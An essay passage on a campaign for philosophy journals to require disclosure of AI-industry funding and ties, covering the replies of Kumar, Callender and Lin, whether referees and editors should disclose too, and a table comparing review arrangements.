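By 12 July more than 200 people had signed the letter, including the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, according to a Chinese account of an article in *Science* (许 2026, *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*). A representative of The Journal of Philosophy wrote under O'Connor and Callender's post that its editors had received the letter and would consider it before they reopened submissions the following month, but did not promise that they would adopt a rule.

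Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, thought that disclosure was reasonable but that the letter gave a misleading picture of his field. He granted that a reader can check an argument without knowing who paid for it. But the reader cannot see which questions the author left out, or whether the author answered a weak objection at length and a strong one in a sentence. Kumar argued in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) that most philosophers who write about AI are critical of it, because journals prefer papers that find problems and academics feel threatened by the technology. He thought that a few enthusiasts with industry funding would make the literature slightly more balanced, and that the Mellon Foundation, which decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants, distorted humanities research far more than AI companies did.

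He also thought that asking about personal relationships went too far. Since O'Connor and Callender compare AI companies to tobacco companies, he worried that some of their supporters would eventually want journals to go beyond disclosure and refuse papers by anyone with industry money. At the end of the essay, he disclosed his own grant, which came partly from the John Templeton Foundation.

Callender replied that a small amount of biased research can do great damage even if most of the field disagrees. Most of the research linking smoking to cancer had public or charitable funding, and a handful of scientists still spread doubt about climate change. Politicians and journalists can quote the one paper that suits them. Kumar answered that he had been addressing the fear that industry had captured the whole field, and that professional and social pressures in the opposite direction were still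 stronger.

Callender and Kumar could both be right, because Callender is talking about the effect a few papers can have outside philosophy and Kumar about what philosophers hear from each other. Neither counted the papers or checked who funded them. If journals required disclosure of every grant, including those from Mellon, Templeton and Open Philanthropy, someone could do both.

Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, supported disclosure but asked whether refusing industry-funded papers would come next. Callender replied that they were asking only for transparency. He thought cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco, and mentioned steps in between. The University of California, for instance, accepts tobacco money but reviews each gift separately.

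Disclosure has a mixed record in medicine. Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* describes nine papers by researchers with money from a foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris. Only one paper named Philip Morris as the ultimate source. A philosopher with a grant from a charity could likewise name the charity and leave out the company or billionaire behind it. According to Williams in *Dangers of Disclosure*, the editors of *PLoS Medicine* warned that disclosure does nothing about the conflict itself and might even make bias worse.

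### Should referees and editors disclose too?

Patrick Lin, who also has ties to the AI industry, signed the letter and then asked why it covered only authors. Referees and editors decide what a journal publishes, so their conflicts of interest seem to matter at least as much. He could imagine a practical reason for leaving them out at first, but wondered whether there was a principled one.

A referee's bias is harder to detect than an author's, because the author's argument is published and critics can answer it, while the referee's report is private. If a referee recommends rejection because the paper would embarrass her employer, nobody outside the journal may ever know. If she approves a friend's paper too easily, readers see only that it passed peer review. Making authors list their grants would do little about biased refereeing in alignment research.

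An editor who knows about a referee's ties can interpret her report better. In the earlier example of a lenient insider and a stricter outsider, the insider's praise raised a paper's chance of being good from 50% to 60%, and the outsider's raised it to 83%. If an editor uses both equally often but doesn't know which one praised a paper, she would have to put the chance at 67%.

Another reader was the only person to answer Lin's question. She suggested that referees should declare any conflict to the journal when they agree to review, and that the journal should decide what to do about it. The author would never see the declaration. Referees could lie, but they would risk their reputations. She also suggested a public page listing editors' interests. She had assumed that journals already did all this.

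Some journals' conflict-of-interest rules cover more than authors' finances. Cambridge University Press's *Publishing ethics* for the journal *Philosophy of Science* requires editors to declare competing interests and step aside where appropriate. Philosophy and the Mind Sciences' *Publication Ethics* counts anything that could undermine fair refereeing or editorial decisions as a conflict. *Science*, which O'Connor and Callender hold up as a model, goes further. Lin pointed out that its policy also covers personal political, religious or ideological beliefs related to a paper's topic if they might bias an author, referee or editor.

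Taken literally, the *Science* policy would require referees to disclose a commitment to causal decision theory before reviewing a paper on FDT, or a belief that AI will destroy humanity before reviewing a paper about that. O'Connor thought such beliefs were different from industry ties, because companies interfere in research deliberately to protect dangerous products. Lin replied that religions and political parties sometimes do the same. An earlier Daily Nous post, *Philosophical Conflicts of Interest*, argues that asking philosophers to make personal disclosures is impractical and, on balance, undesirable. It recommends instead that philosophers start by assuming a thesis is false if they would benefit from its being true. A referee could likewise start by assuming her verdict is wrong if she would benefit from its being right.

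Anonymous review makes some of these rules hard to apply. A referee at a triple-blind journal such as The Journal of Philosophy can't say whether the unnamed author is a friend, though she can disclose that she works for an AI company, has a grant from Open Philanthropy or has defended the opposite view in print. An author's disclosures, such as "consultant to Anthropic and former employee of MIRI", could identify her, so the journal would have to keep them from the referees and the deciding editor until the decision. A managing editor who handles the correspondence could check the author's and referees' disclosures for a shared employer or funder.

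A commenter on the letter suggested a public register of interests, to which philosophers would add their grants, jobs and paid trips as they came up. He meant it for authors, but it would suit referees even better, because a managing editor could look up a referee's funders without asking her, and nobody would learn which paper she had reviewed.

Lin wanted to keep the disclosure rules light. He has been to so many conferences over twenty years that he could not find out who paid for every trip. Callender thought that free travel could matter, and imagined lavish AI ethics conferences in Hawaii for people who had never called for regulation. The burden on referees is a serious concern because philosophy journals already have trouble finding enough of them. Requiring a complete travel history would give people another reason to say no, but they could answer three questions about employers,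 funders and close relationships in a few minutes.

### Which ties each arrangement removes

The four ties that can make a reviewer an insider need different remedies. The table compares the arrangements as they usually work or as their organisers plan them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and who pays | Are the reports public? | Friendship and employer | Shared funder | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
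| Anonymous journal review | editors choose; referees are usually unpaid | rarely | mostly removed, less so in a small field | rarely checked | not removed |
| Forum criticism | critics choose themselves and are mostly unpaid | yes | not removed | not removed | removed if an opponent takes an interest |
| Review paid for by the author's organisation | the organisation does both | if it agrees | removed if it picks strangers | replaced by a tie to the organisation | removed if it picks an opponent |
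| The Unjournal | The Unjournal does both | yes | depends on the evaluator | depends on the evaluator | depends on the evaluator |
| Alignment Journal (planned) | editors choose; donors' money pays | named referees write a guide for readers | visible to readers | visible if disclosed | probably not removed |
| Disclosure by authors only | no change | the author's ties are | the author's industry ties become visible | the author's half becomes visible | no change |

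A shared employer is the easiest tie to deal with, since looking up where two people work takes only seconds. A shared funder would be almost as easy if journals and forums asked about it. Friendship is harder to define, and in a small field an author's friends may be the best-qualified reviewers.

Rules about money and friendship don't prevent reviewers and authors from sharing beliefs. Someone has to look for a competent reviewer who disagrees, or such a person has to volunteer, as titotal did. Open Philanthropy deliberately asked sceptics to review Carlsmith's report, but a journal editor who sends a paper to the person most likely to oppose it risks rejecting a good paper because the referee is hostile. The editor could ask that referee for the strongest objections and have someone else recommend whether to publish.

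More philosophers would also need to know the subject. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, announced *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* in October, an annual volume with a conference in Washington, D.C. Its executive editor, Seth Lazar, says that many philosophers of AI have had to work things out without a real community. If the project succeeds, editors will have more people to ask for a report on an alignment paper, though after a few conferences those people will also know each other.
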